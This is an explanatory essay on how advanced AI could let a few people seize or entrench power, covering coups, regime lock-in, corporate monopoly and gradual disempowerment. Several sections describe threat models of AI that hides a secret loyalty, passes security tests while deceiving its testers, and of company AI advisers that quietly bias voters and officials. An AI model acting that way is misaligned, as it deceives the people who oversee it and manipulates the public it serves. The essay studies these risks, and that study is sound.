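A government's chance of lasting forever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose a government has a 20 percent chance of falling in its first ten years, 10 percent in the next twenty and 5 percent in the next forty, with the risk continuing to halve each time the period doubles. The probability that it survives every period is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which never drops below about 65 percent. If the risk stayed at 20 percent in each period, the probability of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, would be only 11 percent, and it would keep falling toward zero.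 So a government that is far from secure today could still have a good chance of lasting forever if its risk falls quickly enough.

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. He doesn't show how he arrived at that figure, so it is best read as his opinion.

### Where the argument could fail

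Checks against an original copy may not catch every drift in an AI's values. The original has to understand what it is asked to judge, and if the world has changed greatly, that could mean learning almost as much as the AI it is checking. The AI's goals may also rest on ideas that stop making sense. A founder who told it to serve "the nation" might not have considered a time when most residents are digital and can copy themselves. Two copies of the AI could then disagree about what the founder meant, and no fact would settle it.

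Finnveden and colleagues reply that a nervous institution could refuse to think about such questions. It could choose a safe option even if it wasn't the best, ban the arguments that had caused the trouble, and in the extreme case stop all progress in philosophy and technology. They also consider whether every institution that reflects deeply enough would arrive at similar values, in which case only those that refused to reflect could lock in different ones. Their reply works fairly well for a regime that rules the whole world, but a regime with competitors couldn't safely stop learning.

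Those competitors may well exist. Bostrom suggests that a country could use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest of the world, but Caplan thinks modern communications make it highly implausible that the country could keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also judges such an outcome not particularly likely, partly because the rest of the world would resist. MacAskill disagrees, arguing that capabilities grow faster and faster during an intelligence explosion, so even a small lead could soon become decisive.

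Even continued competition might not prevent a regime from becoming permanent. Caplan points out that a few totalitarian states could coexist, as in Orwell's *1984*, because none would show the others' officials a better way to live. MacAskill suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and build it into all their military and police AI, if each could inspect the other's systems. On the other hand, Finnveden and colleagues cite a paper by the economist Robin Hanson in which space settlers vary and compete, so evolution keeps shaping their values. The outcome depends largely on whether attack or defense has the advantage in space, which nobody knows.

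Rulers may not want permanence either. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they could not later change themselves. A dictator who kept the power to change it might one day step down or come to regret what she had done. MacAskill grants this but thinks it less likely than it sounds, because people improve their moral views partly by having to defend them, and nobody can force a dictator to listen.

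A ruler could also make her regime permanent without having planned to. General AI could cause decades' worth of upheaval in a few years, so she might need unusually strong protection just to keep power during her own lifetime. Once she had paid for loyal AI guards and constant inspections, keeping them for another century might cost little. Whatever she valued, staying in power would help her promote it, and stepping down would risk handing control to someone worse.

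The best statistical evidence that dictators who didn't age would still lose power comes from Anders Sandberg, interviewed in Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He used a database of political leaders to estimate how age affects their chance of losing power, then modeled what would happen if they didn't age. In his model, authoritarian leaders stayed in power an average of only four more years, on top of about twelve. Relatively few dictators die of natural causes at home, and most are overthrown by ambitious people close to them. Caplan, by contrast, had said there was an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his life-extension program had worked.

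These two estimates are compatible. Sandberg's is an average that includes many weak rulers whom rivals would have removed anyway, while Stalin had already killed his rivals and ruled until his death. Whether a regime could become permanent depends more on the few most secure dictators than on the average one, and past data include too few of them to show how long they would last.

Sandberg's model also leaves the other dangers to a dictator in place. General AI might remove them by ending his dependence on other people, and a cure for aging would then prolong his rule much more. As a simplification, suppose that a dictator faces the same risk of losing power every year. An average rule of twelve years implies a yearly risk of about 8.3 percent, and the sixteen years without aging imply about 6.3 percent, so aging accounts for roughly 2 percentage points. If loyal AI removed the danger from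 generals and ministers but rulers still aged, the average rule would be about 48 years. If medicine then stopped aging too, nothing in this simplified model would end a dictator's rule.

### What AI already does for autocrats

The most direct evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local protests with police purchases of facial-recognition AI. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest in their area.

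The economists then tested whether the purchases worked. Officials buy more facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a direct comparison of places with more and less of it would be misleading. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest and is outside officials' control. Weather that usually leads to protests led to fewer of them in places that had already invested heavily in the technology.

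The study shows that facial recognition probably reduced local protests, but not that the Communist Party would have been in danger without it. Many protests in China are about issues like unpaid wages and pose little threat to the government. People also still did most of the work of suppressing protests, such as arresting the protesters that cameras identified.

Other research has reached similar conclusions. *How authoritarianism transforms*, an article on digital dictatorship, reports a 2020 finding by the political scientist Xu Xu that digital surveillance leads to more targeted repression, which makes it cheaper for a dictator to buy support. Police who know who the opponents are can arrest them, so the ruler has less need to keep everyone else happy. The article also calls for more case studies and comparisons between countries.

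More recent figures show that repression is growing, but not that AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy worldwide, now counts 92 autocracies, many of which are becoming more repressive, and finds that democracy has fallen back to levels last seen in 1978. In the same article, the political scientist José Kaire links harsher repression to economic liberalization, which many people had expected to weaken dictators. Dictatorships have also lasted longer since 2000, but this is weak evidence about AI because much of the increase came before facial recognition was widely used.

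All of this is still far from permanence. If a typical dictatorship lasts 25 years and its risk of falling is the same every year, that risk is about 4 percent, down from about 10 percent when the typical dictatorship lasted ten years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need an average yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million, almost 60,000 times lower than today's. Better cameras are unlikely to lower the risk that far while a dictator still depends on people who can overthrow him.

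## How could a few people seize control, and how likely is it?

The people who can overthrow a dictator can also stop someone from becoming one. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. He commanded the army, but he still needed soldiers to go along with him, and too few did. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree. Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it.

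Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people whose cooperation a small group would once have needed to seize power. They think a single person might be able to seize power this way, even in an established democracy. They expect the most likely plotters to be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

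They consider AI that may not be able to do every job but outperforms the best human experts in the areas that matter most for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Such AI could arrive before general AI, so the danger of a coup could come before many of the benefits.

### Why a coup needs so many people

Officers in a coup usually want to be on the winning side, so each watches what the others do. If a few units refuse to move, the rest may conclude that the coup will fail and hesitate, which then makes it fail.

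Plotters also have to recruit people in advance, and anyone they approach might report them. If each recruit independently has a 10 percent chance of giving the plot away, a plot with *n* recruits stays secret with probability 0.9 to the power *n*. That is 81 percent with two recruits and 12 percent with twenty. Plotters who could replace eighteen of the twenty recruits with AI would be much harder to catch.

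After a successful coup, the leaders need people to run the country, unless AI can do that too. Davidson and colleagues point out that the new rulers could even replace their own supporters with AI.

That should make potential supporters hesitate. A general who helps a president replace the army with machines also makes himself dispensable. But he may expect a reward, or fear what will happen to him if he refuses and the president finds someone else.

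### AI that obeys one leader

A leader who already holds office could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only her. Davidson and colleagues worry most about this in the armed forces. A powerful head of state could push for military AI to put her commands first, even if the law said otherwise.

She might be able to do this openly, by arguing that nobody has time to consult a lawyer during a missile attack, so the AI should obey any order from the commander-in-chief. The arrangement might seem reasonable until she used it against parliament. Korean soldiers could decide on the night whether to use force, but with AI soldiers, engineers and officials would have made that decision years earlier, when they chose whose orders the machines would follow.

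A leader could also come much closer to seizing control without robot soldiers. Davidson and colleagues expect that loyal AI in government offices could make surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of political opponents much easier. Most of this work is desk work, so AI could do it without a body. This could end in an executive coup, in which the head of a government frees herself from the limits on her office.

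Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes how weak the existing checks on government use of AI are. Only governments may run armies, spy agencies and prisons, and they will use the most advanced AI to do so. Legislatures often lack the access and capacity to supervise this use. Officials can still refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly, but only while humans do those jobs. A tax inspector whose minister tells him to audit every opposition donor can object, lose the file or call a journalist, whereas an obedient AI would carry out the audits.

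### AI with a hidden loyalty

AI could also seem to serve the law while secretly serving one person. Davidson and colleagues compare such an AI to a human spy. They imagine military robots that pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army has deployed them.

Government officials or a foreign power might plant such a loyalty, but Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. A chief executive who had replaced her researchers with AI that obeyed her could tell it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to her, and no other human would have to know. That generation would help to design later ones, so a few compromised systems could produce an entire AI workforce that served her.

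In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the US government relied on one company's AI, and that AI were loyal to the company's chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole government.

A chief executive who planted a hidden loyalty in an AI would need it to reliably deceive everyone except her. Testers might miss the loyalty, but she couldn't be sure the AI was loyal to her either. She couldn't rehearse a coup under realistic conditions without a serious risk of exposure, and another executive might have planted a loyalty of his own.

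### Sole access to the strongest AI

A small group might also gain power because nobody else had AI as capable as theirs. No group has that advantage at the moment. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other on the relevant measures for the last couple of years.

She warns that those few months could matter much more if AI greatly speeds up AI research. If capability doubles every *d* months, a company that is *L* months ahead leads by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*. When capability doubles once a year, a three-month lead makes a company's AI about 19 percent more capable than its rival's. When it doubles every month, the same lead makes the AI eight times as capable, and when it doubles twice a month, 64 times. Capability has no natural unit, so these figures only illustrate how the same lead in time can become a larger lead in capability.

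The company's AI would also give it a great deal of labor. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. A million copies working at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 10 million people. He adds that the physical world might slow them down, for example if they had to wait for a factory to build a weapon they had designed.

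Cotra describes two ways the company could use this advantage to gain power over governments. It could sell its AI to police forces and armies that had no other defense against AI-assisted attacks, so that they came to depend on it completely. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military. Davidson and colleagues add that government officials with exclusive access to such AI could use its skill at strategy, persuasion and hacking to build their power until a coup became possible.

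A company's board might not restrain its chief executive. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that AGI developed by a company would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. Even if it obeyed the governing bodies, the chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, win them over, or ignore them once she had AGI. Otherwise, the largest shareholders would hold the power, and they probably represent a small fraction of society. Corporate governance was never meant to control political power, and nobody has tested whether it can.

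Forethought cites these points in favor of a government-led project. But such a project would also bring the strongest AI closer to the head of government, who already commands an army.

### An estimate of 23 percent

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published estimates by nonplus, a user of the forum LessWrong, of how likely different routes to extreme power concentration are. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent.

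This figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that both happen would put the risk from this scenario at 11.5 percent. Their total estimate would also include the chance of a small group taking control in other ways, such as with less capable AI.

Routes that involve a head of government make up most of the 23 percent and include the two largest routes. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percentage points. If the routes don't overlap, those involving a head of government therefore account for between 11.5 and 15 points.

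In one of them, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. This may not involve a coup, because the autocrat is already in power. 80,000 Hours says that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Many regimes could therefore be a starting point, though few could compete in AI. The ruler's main difficulty would be turning a lead in AI into control over countries that have armies, nuclear weapons and AI of their own. The outcome would count as control by fewer than 25 people only if he shared power with few enough colleagues.

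In the other, a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. The leader has lawful command of the army and the police, and the company has the AI and the engineers who can change whose orders it follows. A leader who tried to seize control through the ordinary civil service would need the help of many more people.

A company acting alone would have to get past its own government, which is the main reason nonplus puts the risk from company leaders fairly low. The government can see the company becoming too powerful and could stop it by sending police to a data center or cutting off the electricity. An alliance with the president would remove much of this obstacle, which helps explain why the combination is more worrying than the company by itself.

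Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, also expects governments to be the greater problem. He thinks they are much more likely to nationalize AI companies, at least in part, than to be overpowered by them. The president's staff might then decide whose wishes the most advanced AI serves.

### Partners or opponents?

Governments and AI companies are already close. *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Trump, and Amodei sat beside President Macron of France. US Senator Chris Murphy called it a "nightmare scene". But leaders often sit next to people they disagree with, so a seating plan is weak evidence that anyone plans to share power.

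In the same year, Anthropic and the US Department of War disagreed over the terms on which the department could use the company's AI. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" about how AI could concentrate power.

This is a real case in which a developer and a government each tried to limit the other's control over AI. If a company can refuse to let its AI do certain work, it acts as a check on the government, a little like an officer who refuses an order. But an unelected company would then decide what an elected government may do with its own armed forces. If the government can dictate the terms, voters keep more control over the company but lose a check on the president.

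The dispute makes an alliance between government and industry look less inevitable. But a president refused by one company may get what she wants from another, so one company's refusal protects the public only if its competitors also refuse or are much less capable.

Contracts are also difficult to enforce. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data about how their AI is used. A company could get the terms it wanted and still be unable to tell whether the government was following them.

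### How much weight can the estimate bear?

For each route, nonplus gives a wide range. The numbers combine direct gut estimates with the output of a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model helps make the estimates consistent with each other, but it adds no data on how often such takeovers happen.

A model of this type can be very sensitive to small disagreements. Suppose a company must pull ahead, its leader must gain control of the AI, the government must fail to notice and the army must fail to respond. If each of these four steps has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole route has a chance of about 6 percent. At 60 percent per step it would be 13 percent, and at 40 percent it would be less than 3 percent. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of any one step is 40 or 60 percent, yet the resulting estimates for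 the whole route differ by a factor of five.

Breaking the problem into steps can also make a risk look too small, because plotters who fail at one step may find a way around it. Listing many routes can make the risk look too large, since each new route adds to the total even if it mostly repeats a danger already counted under another.

The cutoff of 25 people also means that the estimate includes a junta of 20 generals but excludes a ruling class of 500 families, though life under the two might be similar. It includes rulers who turn out to be kind, so it reflects how likely a few people are to gain control and is only a weak guide to how much harm they would do.

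The ranking of routes seems more reliable than the numbers because people can check the reason for it. Heads of government start with soldiers, police and legal authority, and company leaders don't. The ranking would be wrong if AI progress were so fast that a company could overpower its government before officials understood what was happening, which is what concerns Cotra.

### Other estimates

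The LessWrong post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a much higher estimate, a probability of more than 50 percent that the world's current path leads by default to stable autocracy. It argues that AI may displace people too quickly for public awareness, new laws and democratic pressure to correct the problem. A simulation in the post suggests that the time for intervening runs out around 2027.

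That figure isn't directly comparable with 23 percent, because an autocracy might have thousands of people in its ruling class and might arise without anyone seizing power. "By default" also allows for people changing course. The author expects parts of the post to be wrong and asks readers to challenge the assumptions behind the simulation. Each number is one person's judgment, and the gap between them suggests that people know little about how likely these outcomes are.

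Amodei's opinion is of particular interest because he runs one of the companies that could be involved in a takeover. But before discussing the risks in his essay, he warns that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He says AI might not advance as fast as he imagines, or some of the dangers might never happen.

Caplan's 5 percent estimate for a lasting totalitarian world government is lower than either figure, but it covers a narrower outcome and doesn't consider general AI. Someone who accepted his estimate could still think 23 percent was reasonable for a world with superintelligence.

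### The case for doubt

Davidson said in *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he doesn't think anyone at the leading AI companies is explicitly planning a coup. He is worried about incentives. People who want to achieve their goals usually want more influence, and a series of ordinary decisions could leave a few of them with power that nobody can check.

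The army is perhaps the largest obstacle to a sudden coup. Davidson and colleagues agree that armed forces will be cautious about fully autonomous weapons. Armies also buy equipment slowly, so human soldiers might still hold most of the weapons for years after AI could do their job. A president who had automated the tax office and the censors would then still depend on human soldiers if she sent troops to parliament, as Yoon did. But Davidson and colleagues think competition could easily lead armies to rush out autonomous weapons before they have adequate safeguards.

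Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that taking over by force is much harder than many people concerned about AI believe. He is writing about AI that escapes human control, and doubts it will ever overthrow governments by military means. His doubts apply fairly well to a company leader, who would also start without an army. They apply less well to a president, who wouldn't have to defeat the armed forces to command them.

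Competition between AI companies is another source of protection. If several companies have AI of similar quality, a government can use one company's AI to look for hidden loyalties in another's, and it doesn't have to rely on any company for defense against that company's own AI. Cotra agrees that this would help, but points out that it is difficult to keep companies level and that a close race leaves them less time to make their AI safe. Having many suppliers also does little to stop a president from seizing power if they all supply AI that puts the president's orders above the law.

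80,000 Hours points out that most powerful people would have a lot to lose if a rival took over. Billionaires, generals, judges and party leaders all have reasons to resist, and more means to do so than ordinary citizens. But they would have to recognize the danger while they could still act together, and some might decide it was safer to join the likely winner.

Courts, legislatures and elections are a further protection, and have stopped many ambitious leaders. Hadshar, quoted by Zershaaneh Qureshi in an article about a podcast interview, doubts that they will work as well against AI. These checks developed over centuries to deal with people working at human speed and with human abilities. A leader with a huge AI workforce might be able to get around them, for example by issuing new orders faster than judges could strike down the old ones.

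Davidson similarly argues in the interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that democratic institutions might be unable to adapt to an intelligence explosion in time. Judges and lawmakers could use AI too. A parliamentary committee with good AI could read every military contract, which no committee can do now. But this would only help if the committee could get the contracts and its AI was not much weaker than the president's.

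These objections are strongest against a sudden coup by a company. They are weaker against an elected leader who gains control gradually and breaks few laws, because she starts with much of the power that the checks are supposed to protect.

### Would the risk be any different ten years later?

The 23 percent estimate covers superintelligence that arrives at any time this century, so it combines early and late arrivals and doesn't show that an early arrival would be worse.

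The danger from a company with a large lead depends mainly on how fast AI is improving when it takes over AI research. If capability were doubling every month, a three-month lead would be as large in 2040 as in 2030. A ten-year delay would reduce this danger if progress were slower afterward or if more companies had caught up, but would increase it if some of today's competitors had gone bankrupt or merged.

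Whether an autocracy overtakes the democracies depends on who is ahead when superintelligence arrives. Nobody can predict with much confidence how the balance between countries will look in ten years. If the democracies lead today, an early arrival might favor them, whereas a later one would give their rivals more time to catch up.

Hidden loyalties in AI might become easier to detect with time, because researchers could study how to find them in systems that aren't yet powerful enough to help with a coup. But methods for hiding them could improve too. Waiting to build more powerful AI helps if detection improves faster than concealment, and which improves faster probably depends on who pays for the research.

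The risk of a military coup may depend on how many robots armies own when very capable AI arrives. If such AI arrived soon, humans would still do nearly all the fighting, and a would-be dictator would have to build a robot army without anyone stopping her. If it arrived ten years later, armies might already own large numbers of robots, and she might need only new software. An early arrival could be safer in this respect, unless the delay also gave legislators time to decide whose orders the robots must refuse.

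Delaying general AI would probably bring new presidents and chief executives, but there is no reason to expect them to be less ambitious than the present ones. It makes more sense to ask how long the world would have AI that could support a coup before it had good protection against one.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI capable of supporting a coup arrives now, that legislators and engineers need 15 years to put protection in place, and that the chance of a successful coup is 2 percent in each year that the AI exists without protection. The chance of a coup during those 15 years is 1 − 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or about 26 percent. If the AI arrives ten years later and the work on protection continues in the meantime, there are only five years without protection, and the chance falls to about 10 percent.

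But people may not take the danger seriously until they see what the AI can do. The 15 years would then begin only when the AI arrived. The chance of a coup would still be 26 percent after a ten-year delay.

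## Could a monopoly take control without a coup?

A company could gain power without plotting a coup, which is illegal and which someone may stop. It could legally sell the best AI, lobby, and become the government's main source of money. Voters would still elect their leaders, but those leaders would have little choice about what to do.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes what future US elections might look like. Small groups within the parties pick the candidates using AI from big technology companies, and the AI is biased toward people those companies like. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous benefits. Voters, who are getting richer, go along with it. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in.

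### How Apex wins

In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines how a company called Apex AI could take control without a coup. Apex starts only months ahead of its competitors. It holds three of the nine seats on the council that runs US AI development, and it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The advisers probably matter more than the seats, because the other six members can outvote Apex but get much of what they know about a proposal from its AI.

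By 2032, unemployment is rising, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and decides how to redistribute income. The merger that the president wants to block would give one company 60 percent of the computing power behind US AI. Voters might have objected too, but they ask their personal AI advisers about it, and most of these come from the two merging companies. The advisers argue persuasively that the merger is good for the country. Outsiders can't prove that the AI is biased, because weaker models can't find the evidence.

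If the US economy tripled by 2035 while other economies stagnated, and it started with a quarter of world output, it would end up with half. Tripling in six years would require growth of about 20 percent a year.

The story depends on Apex being the only good source of advice. If a second company had made its own forecasts, the president could have compared the two companies' forecasts. Hadshar calls the scenario very stylized. It is more useful for finding weak points like this one than as a forecast.

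### How a lead could last

A lead in AI doesn't automatically become a monopoly. When AI speeds up AI research, a company three months ahead can have far more capable AI than its rival. But if the rival follows the same path, it reaches each level three months later, and it catches up once progress slows. To stay ahead, the leader has to use its lead to hold others back.

Tom Davidson suggests several ways a company could do this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). It could buy most of the world's AI chips, because better algorithms would let it earn more from each chip than anyone else could. It could lobby for rules that favor it, or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. It could also make the government so reliant on its services that breaking up the company would hurt the whole economy.

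A company with the only AI that could do most human work might earn trillions of dollars and spend the money on more chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labor, roughly half of everything it produces.

However, AI can't make goods without factories, mines and robots. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Suppose a company acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories that can build more robots and factories. If this stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. Davidson would bet against such fast growth immediately after AGI, and estimates a doubling time of about a year. The company would then need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, even if nobody else built anything, which would give governments plenty of time to notice.

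He later added that faster doubling is more plausible if AI first improves itself well beyond AGI. He still thinks it unlikely that one company could outgrow the world, but calls the idea "surprisingly plausible".

### When governments stop needing taxpayers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power even if nobody tried to take it from them. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need workers to tax and soldiers to fight. These needs encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did most of the work and brought in most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to keep their citizens educated, healthy or free.

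*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this to the "resource curse" that affects many countries rich in oil or minerals. Its best example is the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had long-serving autocrats and, between 1995 and 2014, natural resources worth a little over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

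A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still treat them well, but it can choose not to. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes the generosity of Oman and other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. They expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolts much less threatening.

Norway is a more hopeful example. It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that other established democracies might cope equally well with AI wealth. But she noted that oil provides only about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue, compared with about 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. She expects nearly all state revenue to come from AI eventually.

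These comparisons are suggestive at best. *The Intelligence Curse* also compares Norway with Congo, and a commenter on its LessWrong version objects that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions caused their different outcomes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are more alike in income, but they differ in many other ways.

Retired people are a counterexample to the argument. They do little paid work, yet they vote, and politicians compete for their support. Hadshar agrees that political power has sources besides economic usefulness, but doubts that these are reliable, partly because AI could quickly change what people believe about who deserves a vote. Retired people also have allies that a jobless population would lack, because workers expect to retire and so have a selfish reason to protect pensioners.

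The obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that it would also give the state economic power over its citizens. People with no other income would risk losing their livelihood if they protested.

Competition wouldn't solve this problem either. A government funded by taxes on ten AI companies needs its citizens as little as one funded by taxes on a single monopoly. The main difference is that ten companies would find it harder to dictate terms to the government, so officials would have more of the power.

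*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while half of all jobs still needed people, governments would still need workers. Governments are also far from depending on AI for revenue today, since taxes on all companies made up only 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022.

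### One country outgrows the others

A country could also come to dominate the world by growing faster than everyone else. Suppose two economies produce 60 and 40 percent of world output and grow at steady rates of 6 and 4 percent a year. To produce 90 percent of world output, the larger one must grow from 1.5 to nine times the size of the other, a sixfold increase in relative size. With continuous compounding at a difference of 2 percentage points, this takes ln(6)/0.02, or about 90 years.

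Davidson thinks growth could speed up after AGI, because an economy could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration. In his simple model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If it starts with output *Y*<sub>0</sub>, its output after *t* years is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

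where *k* sets the speed. With *k* = 0.001, the two economies again start out growing at 6 and 4 percent, but the result is very different.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 15.6 | 960 | 107 | 90% |

The larger economy's share now reaches 90 percent in about 16 years instead of 90 years. That share hardly changes at first, so other countries might not be alarmed until late. The smaller economy never shrinks, and its people end up more than twice as rich as at the start, but they have little influence over a neighbor whose economy is nine times the size of theirs.

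The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so in this model the other countries could outgrow it if they traded with each other. A country would first need more than half of world output, and Davidson thinks AI might raise the US share that far. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar gain would bring the US to about 70 percent. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

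Other countries can also copy what the leader invents, an objection Davidson finds harder to answer. American AI would be most profitable when it worked with factories and workers, and most of those are abroad. It might show people in a German factory how to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots there. The US government could forbid American companies to sell AI for such work abroad, but they would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. If the smaller economy in the example learned enough after ten years to grow as fast as the larger one, their shares would stay at 31 and 69 percent.

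A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay expects much less copying, because once AI does the research, no human will know the secrets and spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small country with a head start of years, or maybe months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the others, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop them from copying. He thinks the most likely version is that the US and its allies tighten their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race, but the US could want to win without being willing to give up profitable trade with Germany.

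Allies might also worry that their partners would later leave them behind. If 51 of 100 equal economies left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold such an alliance together.

### How concentrated is AI now?

No company has a monopoly on advanced AI at the end of 2026. Cotra counts three developers within a few months of each other, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. AI already helps with AI research, and although this has not yet given one company a lasting lead, it could. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

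AI companies are still small compared with the world economy. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, a tenth of the figure 80,000 Hours gives for Walmart. Walmart's revenue equals only about 0.6 percent of world output.

Anthropic also depends on other powerful companies. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, almost twelve years of revenue at the current rate. An announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX among Anthropic's suppliers. Google provides computing that Anthropic needs and is also one of its main rivals in AI.

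Ownership is much more concentrated than the market. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst 2026), an essay on inequality, compares the wealth of two groups at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading in November. The company's roughly 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, while the poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, had a combined net worth of $432 billion. The next day the share price fell 8.5 percent and the families were ahead again. Wealth like this can disappear quickly, but the comparison shows how few people could receive most of the profits from AI.

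### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's founders can keep control of the company without owning most of its shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1 percent in almost all shareholder votes. It pays its owners nothing, and issuing new stock can't dilute it.

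The seven co-founders own a holding company that has the Class F share. If most of the founders agree, they can outvote every other shareholder. If they don't, the share's vote splits the same way as the public's votes. Each founder has promised to give away 80 percent of their stock, but they could give away 98 percent and still keep their say over the Class F vote.

However, another single share, Class T, lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elect a majority of the directors. The trust has five seats, one of them empty, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. Mowshowitz says the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

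The founders lose control once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust would then become the most powerful body in the company. Normally, retirement and death would end the founders' control within a few decades. If AI medicine stopped aging, three founders who stayed on could keep their majority for centuries.

Concentrated control is common in the industry. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap also have shares with extra votes. Controlling a company in this way doesn't give anyone power over a government. But if Anthropic ever became as dominant as Apex, its seven founders and five trustees would together be well under the limit of 25 people in nonplus's estimate.

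### What could stop a monopoly?

Copying has kept leads short so far. Davidson points out that the Chinese developer of DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved American training methods. Even the performance graph OpenAI published when it announced its o1 model made it easier for others to build something similar. Selling access to a model also lets competitors train their own models on its answers. A company could avoid this by keeping its best AI to itself, but it would give up much of the revenue it needed to stay ahead.

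Courts can break up monopolies, but they are slow. The US government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and the Supreme Court didn't order its breakup until 1911. Five years might be too long if AI were improving as fast as it does in the Apex story. Antitrust cases also depend on judges and officials who can assess the evidence independently, but in that story the government gets its economic forecasts from the company it wants to restrain.

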